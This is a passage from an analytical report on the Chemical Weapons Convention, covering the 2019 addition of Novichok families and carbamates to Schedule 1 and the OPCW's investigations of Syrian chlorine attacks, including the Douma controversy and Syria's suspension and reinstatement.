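Only a state party can propose adding a chemical to a schedule, just as only a state party can request a challenge inspection. The Director-General and the scientific advisers have no power to propose additions. No state made a proposal in the treaty's first 21 years. The first two came in late 2018, after an unscheduled nerve agent had poisoned people in two English towns, and they led to four new entries on Schedule 1.

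### The procedure in Article XV

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides two ways to change the treaty. Amending the main text requires a special conference, which meets only if a third of the states parties support considering the amendment. A single negative vote there defeats the amendment, and an adopted amendment takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified or accepted it. Administrative and technical changes to the annexes follow a simpler procedure, as do all changes to the Annex on Chemicals, even politically sensitive ones.

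A state party begins by sending its proposed text and supporting information to the Director-General, who passes them on to all other states parties. Any state party may add information. The Director-General has 60 days from receipt of the proposal to evaluate its possible consequences for the treaty. The Executive Council has 90 days from receipt to recommend that states parties adopt or reject it.

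States parties then have another 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, it becomes final without a vote. If even one objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference, which decides it as a matter of substance, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies states parties of the approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets another period. The change binds every state party without ratification, including any that opposed it.

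The table shows how the two proposals moved through these steps. The day counts run from the date of submission or receipt.

| Step | Time limit | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | None | 16 October 2018 | Received 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 (day 59) | 29 January 2019 (day 60) |
| Council recommendation | 90 days | 14 January 2019 (day 90): adopt | 25 February 2019 (day 87): vote to recommend adoption failed |
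| Objection | 90 days after receiving the recommendation | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Conference decision | Next session | 27 November 2019: adopted | 27 November 2019: adopted without one of its five groups |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notification on 10 December 2019 | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

In one passage, Kelle gives the last date as 20 June. But 180 days after 10 December is 7 June, which is also the date in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

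### From Salisbury to a proposal

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury. It also affected two police officers. In late June Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, found a discarded perfume bottle. Sturgess sprayed her wrists from it and fell ill within 15 minutes. She died nine days later, the only person the nerve agent killed. British authorities identified it as a Novichok and charged two Russian intelligence officers with the Salisbury attack. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia has consistently denied carrying out the attack or ever researching or producing such agents.

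OPCW staff collected their own samples at Britain's request, and independent laboratories confirmed that the chemical was the one Britain had reported. The OPCW's findings described it as a toxic chemical and did not use the word Novichok. The general-purpose criterion already made its use illegal, but it was not on any schedule, so no laboratory had to declare making it.

Governments were slow to use Article XV. Kelle identifies Guatemala as the first state party to mention a possible change to the schedules, in a question at a Council meeting on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a change, but he had no power to propose one. Instead, he had the Scientific Advisory Board study the new agents. The Board had been unable to confirm earlier reports of them. It now found no commercial source or current use for any of the families it reviewed, and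 recommended that states consider changing the schedules. The Director-General had also asked governments for information, but only Russia publicly acknowledged replying.

### Two ways to describe the same agents

The joint proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States described two families of chemicals. Chemicals in both families have a phosphorus atom bonded to a fluorine atom and to a nitrogen-containing branch called an amidine. In one family, a carbon group is bonded directly to the phosphorus, while in the other, which reportedly includes the Salisbury agent, the carbon group is attached through an oxygen atom. Each family has four variable positions for groups of up to ten carbons.

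Kelle estimates the number of molecules from the 879 alkyl groups that also determine the size of the sarin family. Two of the positions can hold a hydrogen atom instead, so each has 880 options. The other two groups are attached to the same nitrogen atom, and swapping them does not produce a different molecule. There are 879 ways to make them identical and 879 × 878 ÷ 2 = 385,881 ways to make them different, which gives 386,760 pairs. The total is:

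880 × 880 × 386,760 = 299,506,944,000

This is about 300 billion, not counting groups with rings. It also excludes salts, which Kelle says remove any theoretical limit.

Kelle presents the figure as an estimate for the joint proposal, but it covers only one of the two families. The other has the same options in its four positions, so together they would contain about 6 × 10¹¹ molecules. The figure for each family may be too high, however, depending on how the ten-carbon limit on the amidine branch is read. If the ten carbons include the one at the centre of the branch, as the example chemicals suggest, the attached group can have at most nine. That position then has 373 options, and each family has about 1.3 × 10¹¹ members. Either count is tens of millions of times the size of the sarin family.

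Russia's proposal had five groups and mostly named chemicals much more precisely.

| Russian group | Contents | Number of molecules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amidines linked through oxygen | 6 |
| 2 | An amidine with a direct carbon bond | 1 |
| 3 | A related chemical with a guanidine branch, which contains more nitrogen | 1 |
| 4 | Two families of carbamates | Large, with groups of up to ten carbons |
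| 5 | Formaldoximes | 14 |

In group 1, one position can hold a methyl or an ethyl group, and the two groups on the nitrogen can both be methyl, both be ethyl, or be one of each. The remaining position is fixed, so the group contains 2 × 3 = 6 molecules. The joint proposal already covered everything in groups 1 and 2.

### Breadth or precision

In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2019), Russia's ambassador criticised the joint proposal as both too abstract and too limited. He pointed out that its sponsors had illustrated a family with a chemical almost three times as heavy as the one found in Salisbury. He said they could cite no scientific literature on it and that it might not exist or might not be toxic. He also objected to the OPCW's plan to obtain registry numbers for chemicals that nobody had made. But he complained that two families were too few, because Russia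 had given the Scientific Advisory Board more than 300 pages on several hundred compounds.

His criticism of the examples has some support. Kelle confirms that the example chemicals had not previously appeared in the literature on Novichoks, and critics thought members with such long chains might have relatively low toxicity. But Shulgin relied on Schedule 1's toxicity condition, and a chemical can also qualify if it resembles a listed agent and states expect it to have comparable properties. The sarin entry has had the same ten-carbon limit since 1997, although nobody has tested most of its members. Russia's own carbamate families also allow groups of up to ten carbons.

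Broad definitions were meant to ensure that small chemical changes would not take an agent off the list. Stewart (2019), in *Statement by Nicola Stewart, Deputy Permanent Representative of the United Kingdom*, said that Russia's narrow definitions risked creating loopholes because they left out close and highly toxic relatives of the Salisbury agent. Broad definitions would also do little to hinder legitimate work. Van den IJssel (2019), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Paul van den IJssel*, told the Council on behalf of the Netherlands that neither family had any known permitted use, as the Secretariat's assessment had confirmed.

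The figure of 300 billion makes the practical difference between the proposals look larger than it was. If the limit were four carbons instead of ten, Kelle's method would give 9 × 9 × 36 = 2,916 molecules in each family. Nearly all the other molecules have longer chains, and Russia doubted that those were toxic. The sponsors could have accepted a much lower limit and still covered hundreds of times as many amidines as Russia did. But they would have had to decide at what chain length the molecules stopped being dangerous, and there was little public evidence to help them. Because there was also no legitimate trade to protect, they had good reason to choose the higher limit.

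### Why the formaldoximes failed

The Director-General's evaluation found that Russia's first four groups could go on Schedule 1 but that the formaldoximes did not meet the criteria. The European Union (2019) said that experts in its member countries who analysed the proposals agreed with the Secretariat's conclusions. British experts also agreed.

The published record gave little reason to treat the formaldoximes as weapons. Some appear in Soviet chemistry papers and patents from the late 1960s and early 1970s. Kelle found that these documents mentioned pesticides, mostly indirectly, and did not connect the chemicals with warfare. Publications outside Russia began to call them Novichoks in the late 2000s but offered no evidence that they were. The criteria for Schedule 1 include whether a state developed a chemical as a weapon and whether it is toxic enough to be used as one, and nobody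 had shown either for the formaldoximes. They somewhat resemble sarin's family, but resemblance counts only if the chemicals have, or can be expected to have, comparable properties.

The public literature had no verifiable toxicity data on the amidines either, but unlike the other chemicals, one of them had been used in Salisbury and had killed a person in Amesbury. The carbamates were documented in patents that the US Army obtained in the 1980s after research into their use in warfare. The public evidence for the guanidine chemical was weaker. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, had described it in a book.

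Kelle adds that formaldoximes probably break down quickly in water, unlike the persistent chemical used in Salisbury. This is good evidence that the attackers did not use a formaldoxime. It is weaker evidence against listing formaldoximes in Schedule 1, because listing does not require a link to a particular attack, although stability can help make a chemical usable as a weapon.

Stewart gave a broader reason for leaving the formaldoximes out. The negotiators had agreed on the criteria by consensus, and she argued that industry needed governments to apply them correctly and consistently. Listing a doubtful group to secure a political agreement would have made it easier to do the same with a chemical that companies use.

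### From a failed vote to consensus

The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, according to OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019). Russia disassociated itself from the decision but did not block it. Shulgin called the proposal politically motivated. He had wanted the Council to consider both proposals together, and he complained that the Secretariat had ignored Russia's additional information when evaluating the joint one. The Director-General had sent that information to all states parties, as Article XV requires. The article does not specify how much weight he must give it in his evaluation.

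Russia's proposals came before the Council on 25 February. Britain said it could accept the first four groups, but Russia had submitted all five as a package. Russia refused to remove the fifth, according to a Canadian diplomat cited in Sanders-Zakre's *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (2019). The Council then voted against recommending the package. The Director-General warned that day that the spirit of consensus had "steadily eroded" (OPCW, *Opening Remarks of the Director-General*, 2019).

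The vote exposed a gap in Article XV, which covers recommendations to adopt or reject a proposal but not a Council that fails to agree on either. The Secretariat treated the failed vote as a recommendation to reject and started the 90-day period for objections. In its *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019), the Russian Federation protested that the Council had only declined to recommend adoption and that the Secretariat had no authority to interpret the Council's votes.

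Russia's reading is closer to the text, but it would have kept Russia's own proposal from reaching the Conference. A proposal goes to the Conference only when a state objects to a recommendation, and on Russia's reading there was no recommendation to object to. Under the Secretariat's reading, Burundi was able to object on 9 April and send the Russian proposal to the Conference. The Conference later avoided the question. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) refers only to the "outcome" of the Council meeting and to a state's objection to the Secretariat's note about it.

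Russia objected to the joint proposal on the same day as Burundi's objection. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia's foreign ministry called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view". Britain's ambassador called Russia's objection a cynical attempt to undermine the OPCW. Without that objection, the two amidine families could have entered Schedule 1 around mid-October 2019, about eight months earlier than they did.

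On 30 April Russia suggested talks with the three sponsors to combine the proposals, but the sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the formaldoximes, which had no chance of winning enough support, and this removed the main objection to its proposal. On 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus with a single stroke of the gavel. CBW Events, which published reports from the conference, observed that few would have predicted this a year earlier.

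Under the compromise, the sponsors kept their broad chemical families, and Russia added carbamates from an American research programme to a list of agents associated with a Soviet one. The concession was easy to make because no industry had a stake in the carbamates and Britain had already said it could support their inclusion.

### The four new entries

The Secretariat combined the two decisions into one text. It numbered the new entries from 13 because the precursors on Schedule 1 already had numbers 9 to 12.

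| Entry | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A.13 | A Novichok family: amidines with a carbon group or hydrogen bonded directly to phosphorus | Joint proposal, including Russia's group 2 |
| 1.A.14 | A Novichok family: amidines linked through oxygen, reportedly including the Salisbury agent | Joint proposal, including Russia's group 1 |
| 1.A.15 | One Novichok with a guanidine branch | Russia's group 3 |
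| 1.A.16 | Two families of carbamates, which are not Novichoks | Russia's group 4 |

Carbamates are on the list because they interfere with acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme the nervous system needs to work. Sarin and the Novichoks act on the same enzyme, but carbamates lack their phosphorus core. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States studied carbamates as warfare agents during the Cold War but never made them into weapons. The case for listing them was therefore weaker under the criterion of past development than under the one on toxicity and other properties.

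Some of the newly listed chemicals were already on Schedule 2. The catch-all entry 2.B.04 covers chemicals in which phosphorus is bonded to one small carbon group, so it already included the guanidine chemical and the members of 1.A.13 with such a bond. For these, the amendment replaced moderate controls with strict ones. The chemicals in 1.A.14, which include the agent reportedly used in Salisbury, have no such bond, so that agent moved from no schedule to the strictest one.

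### Publicity and proliferation

Listing a chemical requires governments to publish its structure, which might help someone who wants to make it. This was one reason the Novichoks stayed off the schedules for so long. According to the Arms Control Association, Western governments knew about the Soviet programme by the 1990s but did not try to include the agents in the treaty because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of nerve agents.

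Britain still had this concern in 2019. Stewart told the Council that her government had tried to inform other states without revealing the agent's exact nature to non-state groups, and she criticised "unprotected national papers", including details in Russia's proposal. The joint proposal described a broad family, which reveals less than a narrow entry. It covered the Salisbury agent without naming it, and its examples were at the far end of the permitted range. Russia's short entries and their examples drew attention to particular molecules, and these examples are now in the Annex beside those of the joint proposal.

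Governments also had to publish details of the proposed entries to consult industry about them. The OPCW had not publicly disclosed the contents of Russia's proposal, but they became known in August 2019, when the US Commerce Department asked companies whether the additions would affect legitimate business.

Secrecy also makes it harder to protect people. In 2018 the Scientific Advisory Board could find no verifiable information in the open literature on how to detect the new agents, treat people exposed to them or choose protective equipment. Laboratories and emergency services need such information before an attack. The Board asked governments to share what they knew with the Secretariat in ways that limited the risk of proliferation. Sharing it this way would have met some of this need without publication.

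The argument for secrecy was stronger in 1993 than in 2019. By 2019, Mirzayanov's book had been in print for about a decade, and the attack had made the agents known worldwide. A schedule entry also identifies a chemical without explaining how to make it. Listing the Novichoks therefore probably added little risk, while leaving them off would have kept them outside routine declarations and inspections.

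### What changed after June 2020

The Schedule 1 rules on production, declarations and inspections now apply to the new chemicals. A state that makes any of them at its single small-scale facility must describe the facility to the OPCW and declare each year's planned work in advance. The OPCW wrote *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) to prepare governments for these requirements. Kelle explains that it distinguishes four situations, based on whether a state already has a declared Schedule 1 facility and whether it works with the new chemicals there.

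In the OPCW's *Financial, Administrative, and Programme and Budget Implications of the Follow-up Activities* (2019), the Director-General predicted that the joint proposal would not significantly increase inspections and that existing resources would cover the training and new technical procedures. He made the same forecast for Russia's proposals. These forecasts are plausible for chemicals with no civilian market, and they suggest that the OPCW did not expect to find many new facilities.

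It is unclear how many states had to change their declarations. Kelle infers that some did, because the OPCW added several of the chemicals to its Handbook on Chemicals. Neither the Handbook nor the annual totals give the names of the laboratories or their reasons for making the chemicals. Defensive research is a likely reason, since laboratories need samples to test detectors and treatments.

The clearest practical gain was in chemical analysis. The Novichoks named in the two decisions had no registry numbers when the Conference approved the decisions, but the consolidated text issued in December 2019 added them. OPCW experts then checked measurements of some of the new agents, and the Council approved the measurements for the database that inspectors and designated laboratories use to identify samples. The Scientific Advisory Board had recommended making such data available. Independent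 researchers also published work on detecting and decontaminating the agents. Better data on known agents can help chemists recognise a related one. This mattered within months, when the agent used against Alexei Navalny was found to be outside all four entries.

A state does not have to declare a facility that worked with the newly listed chemicals if it dismantled the facility before the listing took effect on 7 June 2020. Former Soviet scientists say that the Novichoks were first developed at a research institute's branch in Shikhany, Russia. In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the site. The Arms Control Association pointed out that if the demolition was complete by the June 2020 date, Russia would not have to declare the site.

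## Chlorine attacks in Syria and enforcement against an unscheduled chemical

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under international pressure, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Other countries removed and destroyed the chemical weapons it declared. Syria kept its chlorine, which any country needs for its water supply, and investigators later found that Syrian helicopters had dropped cylinders of it on opposition-held towns. Because chlorine is on no schedule, the case against Syria for these attacks depended on the general-purpose criterion, under which a toxic chemical is a weapon if its holder intends to use it as one.

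### Why chlorine was left off the lists

The German army released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. Under the treaty's guidelines, chlorine would fit Schedule 3, which includes phosgene, another gas used in that war.

Chlorine differs from phosgene in the size and spread of its trade. Companies mostly use phosgene on the site where they make it, but suppliers ship chlorine as a liquefied gas in pressurised cylinders. In its latest investigation report on Syria, the OPCW (2026) lists chlorine's uses as water purification, disinfection, bleaching and the manufacture of antiseptics, paints, plastics, pharmaceuticals, textiles and solvents. World output is tens of millions of tonnes a year, so practically every industrial producer would exceed the 30-tonne threshold. The guidelines are flexible, so negotiators could leave chlorine out of the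 schedules.

Chlorine's absence from the schedules is easy to misread. Asharq Al-Awsat's report on one of the attacks, *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town*, describes chlorine as "not an internationally banned toxin" and then explains that using any chemical in armed conflict is banned. The treaty does not ban sarin, a listed chemical, outright either, so the contrast between chlorine and listed chemicals is smaller than the report suggests.

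### The investigating bodies and their powers

The OPCW set up its Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. The Mission could not name the attacker. Its mandate for the town of Douma, quoted in a redacted interim report that Bellingcat (2020) put online, was to "gather facts" about the alleged use and report to the Director-General. Abou Rahal (2024), in *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*, reports that the OPCW found use or likely use in 20 cases. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counts at least 217 attacks since 2011, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *سورية ترحب بقرار منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية*. Part of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of collecting samples and finding witnesses in a war zone, so the OPCW's figure is not an estimate of the total.

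In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a second body, the UN–OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify those responsible. It attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces, at Talmenes in 2014 and at Sarmin and Qmenas in 2015. Russia, Syria's main ally, vetoed renewal of the Mechanism's mandate three times in October and November 2017, and the Mechanism closed. On 10 April 2018, three days after the attack on Douma, Russia also vetoed a replacement.

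Supporters of attribution then turned to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the Conference instructed the Technical Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It investigates cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the Mechanism reached no final conclusion.

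The team establishes facts, but it cannot convict anyone or compel anyone to hand over evidence. Only the OPCW's governing bodies can make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty. The team passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares files for criminal prosecutions over Syria.

Russia maintains that the Conference exceeded its powers in 2018. In *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, the team's head, Oñate (2023), recounted that when he asked Russia for information about Douma, it replied that the treaty's duty to cooperate did not apply. The Conference relied on Article VIII, which makes it responsible for overseeing the Convention and reviewing compliance. Russia's objection is weak on this point, because the Conference can hardly review compliance with a ban on use without asking who used the weapon.

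### Four chlorine attacks

The team has published five reports, four of which cover chlorine attacks. The other, the fourth report, attributed a sulfur mustard attack at Marea to Islamic State in 2024. In each of the four chlorine cases, the team found that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped one or more cylinders. Details of the earliest finding come from al-bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern affairs, and those for Douma come from the OPCW (2023) report.

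| Attack | What the team found | People harmed | Report published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | At least one cylinder hit a cave system near a hospital | 35 named people injured, dozens more affected, no deaths | January 2026 |
| Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | A cylinder broke through a hospital roof | At least 30 affected | April 2020 |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | At least one cylinder released chlorine over the town | About a dozen treated | April 2021 |
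| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Two cylinders hit residential buildings | 43 killed, dozens more affected | January 2023 |

The standard for all four findings is "reasonable grounds" to believe, which international commissions of inquiry normally apply. It requires a sufficient and reliable body of information, but is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that many criminal courts require. The team bases each finding on more than one kind of evidence. For Kafr Zeita, it reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples.

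Syria's former government argued that a chemical attack in an open valley such as the one at Kafr Zeita would have been militarily futile. According to SNHR (2026), the team agreed that chlorine had limited direct military effect but assessed that forces had used it elsewhere in Syria to intimidate people and impose control. The attack on Douma is consistent with that explanation, since the armed group holding the town negotiated its surrender the next morning. But the gas may not have been decisive, because Syrian forces were also bombarding the town heavily with conventional weapons.

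### Proving the use of a gas that disperses

Chlorine disperses quickly and ends up largely as chloride, which is also in table salt. Its effects on people can also have other causes. Investigators therefore look for a pattern of chemical traces and physical damage that would be hard to explain any other way.

The Kafr Zeita case shows the method in the most detail because the OPCW had the cylinder itself. It was recovered the day after the attack, and the Fact-Finding Mission received it in April 2017. In October 2024, the Investigation and Identification Team took 12 new samples of its rust, paint and brass valve.

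Chlorine gas forms a corrosive mixture when it meets moist air, so a leaking cylinder should corrode most where the gas escapes. Two laboratories found about seven times as much chloride in the rust at the cylinder's neck as in the rust on its body. Rust in a rural area far from the sea normally contains almost no chloride. Rust from inside the cylinder had the highest concentration, which is consistent with long storage of chlorine.

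The paint showed a similar gradient. The team commissioned research that identified a chemical marker left when chlorine reacts with this type of paint. The marker was 21 times more concentrated at the base of the neck than on the body. Household bleach can also leave this marker, so the team could not rule out from the paint alone that someone had poured bleach over an empty cylinder.

The brass valve provided better evidence against bleach. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show that its broken surface had turned from yellow to red-brown. Laboratory analysis showed that the surface had lost most of its zinc and was about 95 per cent copper, compared with 62 per cent in the metal beneath. In a forensic laboratory's later tests on similar brass, chlorine gas turned the metal red-brown within half an hour, bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid caused only slight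 browning after a day.

The colour also helped to date the exposure. Photographs of another cylinder, taken after the Saraqib attack, showed fresh brass discolouring visibly within two weeks, so the vivid colour at Kafr Zeita meant that the valve had been exposed to chlorine very recently. The team knew of no other attack reported nearby at the right time, so it ruled out the theory that someone had brought in a cylinder from an earlier strike.

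The cylinder's front end bulged, which a ballistics expert attributed to a fast impact, at about 120 metres a second in his simulations. The cylinder had no rocket motor or traces of explosives, and it was far too large for any artillery known to have been used in the conflict. People at the scene had photographed part of a metal cradle of the kind used to stabilise a falling munition. Another expert simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to find those that would produce the same impact.

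Witnesses linked this object to an attack on a particular evening. Spotters, who warned local people of approaching aircraft, had reported a helicopter. At least 13 witnesses described a smell like chlorine cleaning products, and at least 14 saw a dark yellow cloud spread through the valley. The team identified 62 people with matching symptoms. Two toxicologists, working from anonymised accounts, found that the symptoms were consistent with chlorine exposure but could have had other causes.

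Investigators need different evidence to show who flew the helicopter. In the Douma case, they inferred this from evidence of opportunity and command, which is less direct than the chemical evidence. Observers recorded five helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:38, and others saw five circling over the town, 8 to 15 minutes' flight away, between 19:10 and 19:38. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled that airspace, and the team received no conclusive information that anyone but Syria operated these helicopters. It also had credible information that the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit, commanded a squadron at the base.

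The Kafr Zeita investigation has limits too. It began more than seven years after the attack, and the team never reached the site, although Syria's new authorities gave it documents and access to the country. A cylinder's markings alone are also weak evidence of who made it into a weapon. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) corrected the report's table of markings, noting that industrial gas cylinders are intended for multiple uses. Even so, a hoaxer would have had to reproduce two chemical gradients as well as the condition of the brass and the impact damage, and the team found no evidence that anyone had tried.

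### The dispute over Douma

Syria and Russia claimed that armed groups and the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, had staged the Douma attack with Western support. The United States, Britain and France launched air strikes on Syria a week after the attack, before the OPCW had reached any conclusion.

The Fact-Finding Mission could not visit the two buildings until 21 and 25 April, two weeks or more after the attack. In its interim report in July, the mission found possible evidence of chlorine but none of sarin or a similar nerve agent, according to al-bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018). It also found no sign that two sites named by the Syrian authorities were rebel chemical weapons workshops. In its final report, in March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. It said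 the chemical was likely chlorine gas and called it "possible" that the two yellow cylinders were the source.

Two OPCW employees disputed how the organisation had reached this result. Ian Henderson studied the cylinders and concluded that they were more probably placed by hand than dropped from the air. Activists published his paper in May 2019. Brendan Whelan, who had written most of a first draft of more than 100 pages, alleged that the OPCW had manipulated the evidence to reach a predetermined conclusion. The draft mentioned a non-chemical incident as one possible explanation of the deaths but did not rule out a chemical attack.

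Their supporters' most serious scientific point concerns the cause of death. In TRANSCEND's *‘Highly Protected’*, a critic of the OPCW says that its staff consulted toxicologists in Germany in June 2018 who ruled out chlorine as the cause, and that the final report's timeline omitted the trip. The critic also says that the OPCW has never explained the omission or answered the assessment.

Al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) reports the OPCW's replies. Its writer has also written a book against the sceptics. The OPCW said Henderson's paper concerned who was responsible, which the Fact-Finding Mission had no power to decide, and told him to give it to the new investigation team. It added that Whelan and the other drafters had agreed in writing to the published interim report. According to the article, the final report dealt with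 most of the material held back from the draft. In 2020 an internal inquiry accused Henderson and Whelan of deliberately breaching confidentiality, and the Director-General told states that the two men had had "manifestly incomplete information" about the investigation.

The 2023 investigation addressed more of the substance than these replies, which are mostly about procedure. Its ballistics and munitions experts found that the damage to both cylinders was inconsistent with placing them by hand. Analysis of 70 samples showed a pattern of chlorine exposure around the cylinders at both sites, including identical chemical traces in conifer wood from the two buildings. Anyone faking this pattern would have had to guess which samples inspectors would later collect.

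The team attributed the deaths to the roof cylinder rapidly releasing a very high concentration of gas into the building. Some victims had apparently followed the usual advice to seek higher ground in a chemical attack and moved from the basement to the upper floors, closer to the source. Two independent models of the gas's spread supported this account, and a new toxicologist found the symptoms consistent overall with chlorine. This is a plausible answer to the German assessment, but outsiders cannot properly compare the two expert opinions unless the OPCW publishes both.

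In April 2018 the Syrian government brought medical staff from Douma to The Hague, where Russia had promised they would testify that footage of the attack was false. In December 2024, two doctors and a nurse from the group told Abou Rahal that security officials had forced them to deny the attack. One said an investigator's gun lay on the table, pointing towards him. Their later account agrees with the physical evidence, unlike their earlier one, though people may have reasons to change their story when a government falls.

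In late 2025, an International Labour Organisation tribunal awarded Whelan €20,000 of the €350,000 in compensation he had claimed. The judges ruled that the OPCW had disciplined him without due process, but they did not rule on what happened in Douma. His supporters called the decision a vindication.

The evidence for a helicopter attack is much stronger than the evidence for staging. However, the OPCW made the dispute harder to settle by keeping its experts anonymous and much of their work secret. It had good reasons to protect witnesses, but readers who already distrusted the organisation had little they could check.

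### Suspension of Syria's rights

The Saraqib report came out on 12 April 2021. Syria rejected it as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Later that month the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights and some other membership privileges, the first time it had done this to any state. Syria remained a member, bound by all its duties under the treaty.

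In November 2023 the Conference went further, deciding that Syria's continued possession and use of chemical weapons had damaged the treaty's object and purpose. It also urged states to prevent transfers to Syria of toxic chemicals, their precursors and dual-purpose manufacturing equipment, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*. This measure applied whether or not a chemical was on a schedule.

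These penalties did not force Syria to cooperate. Assad's government never let the Investigation and Identification Team into the country, and Russia's veto protected the government from stronger Security Council measures. Suspension mattered mainly as a formal judgement by other governments, and it left Syria's next government with rights to regain.

### After Assad's fall

Assad fled on 8 December 2024. Two months later, Syria's new president promised OPCW investigators full access. The old government had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. About a year after the change of government, Syria's representative said at a meeting that OPCW staff had made eight deployments and visited 23 sites (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). At the same meeting,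 Russia still accused the OPCW of fabricating evidence and using "mock witnesses", and China asked the OPCW to follow proper procedures and rely on solid evidence.

In October 2025 the Executive Council approved faster destruction of any weapons found and encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension. Syria and Qatar were among the decision's 53 state sponsors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets left from Assad's rule. In July the Council restored Syria's voting rights and approved plans to destroy part of the stockpile at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The items due for destruction included materials used to make a nerve agent.

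In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Inspectors found more suspected equipment in early November, and Syria's emergency minister said Damascus had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the restored rights but called for the destruction of all remaining weapons, further investigation of past attacks and action against the perpetrators. According to Arab News, Syria wants a timetable for completing inspections and destruction and for ending the exceptional measures it still faces.

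### Would listing chlorine have changed anything?

The OPCW investigated the attacks and the Conference suspended Syria's rights even though chlorine was unscheduled. Listing chlorine would not have made the attacks any more illegal.

Schedule 3 declarations would also have been unlikely to expose preparations for the attacks. They do not cover storage, so a waterworks or an air base with a stock of chlorine would have had nothing to report. Adding a storage threshold would have revealed little more. If each cylinder held 100 kilograms, a site would need 300 cylinders to reach 30 tonnes, while a helicopter crew needs only one or two for an attack.

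The trade rules that come with listing chlorine would have helped slightly more. Before Syria joined in 2013, exporters would have needed an end-use certificate for every shipment of chlorine, but the Syrian government would have signed the certificates itself. Once Syria was a state party, this requirement would have ended. The 2023 call to stop transfers went further than a listing would have, but it came after all four attacks in the table.

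The team found that Syrian aircraft dropped sarin, a Schedule 1 chemical, on Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, before and after the chlorine attack on the same town. Syria had also left the nerve-agent materials found in 2026 out of its declarations for more than a decade. A government willing to lie about chemicals on the strictest schedule would not have been more honest about chlorine if it had been listed on Schedule 3.

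Listing sarin at least identified a stockpile that other countries could demand from Syria and destroy. Doing the same with chlorine would have left Syrians short of safe drinking water, which is the main reason listing it would have achieved so little.

Listing chlorine in Schedule 3 would have given the OPCW regular figures on its production and trade, which inspectors might have used to trace a cylinder's origin. But the OPCW would also have had to add chlorine plants around the world to the Schedule 3 sites, which it already inspects only once every few decades on average. Inspecting the plants would have revealed little about what an air force was doing with cylinders bought from a supplier.

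## Unscheduled nerve agents, toxins, incapacitants and riot control agents

Chlorine is unscheduled because so many people need it. Governments have also accused other states of using chemicals that are unscheduled for other reasons. The general-purpose criterion covers all of these chemicals, but states parties have a more specific rule for some of them.

| Chemical | Why it is unscheduled | Rule that decides whether a use is lawful |
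|---|---|---|
| The nerve agent in Alexei Navalny's 2020 samples | It fits none of the entries | General-purpose criterion |
| Epibatidine, a toxin | States listed only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin | General-purpose criterion, whatever the toxin's origin |
| Most chemicals that act on the central nervous system | Many have uses in medicine or farming | The condition on types and quantities, as the Conference interpreted it in 2021 |
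| CS, a tear gas | A riot control agent is unscheduled by definition | Article I, which bans riot control agents as a method of warfare |

### The nerve agent in Navalny's samples

Navalny, a Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a domestic flight on 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new Schedule 1 entries took effect. He spent two days in a Siberian hospital before a medical flight took him to Germany. A German military laboratory concluded that someone had poisoned him with a Novichok, according to The Moscow Times (2020).

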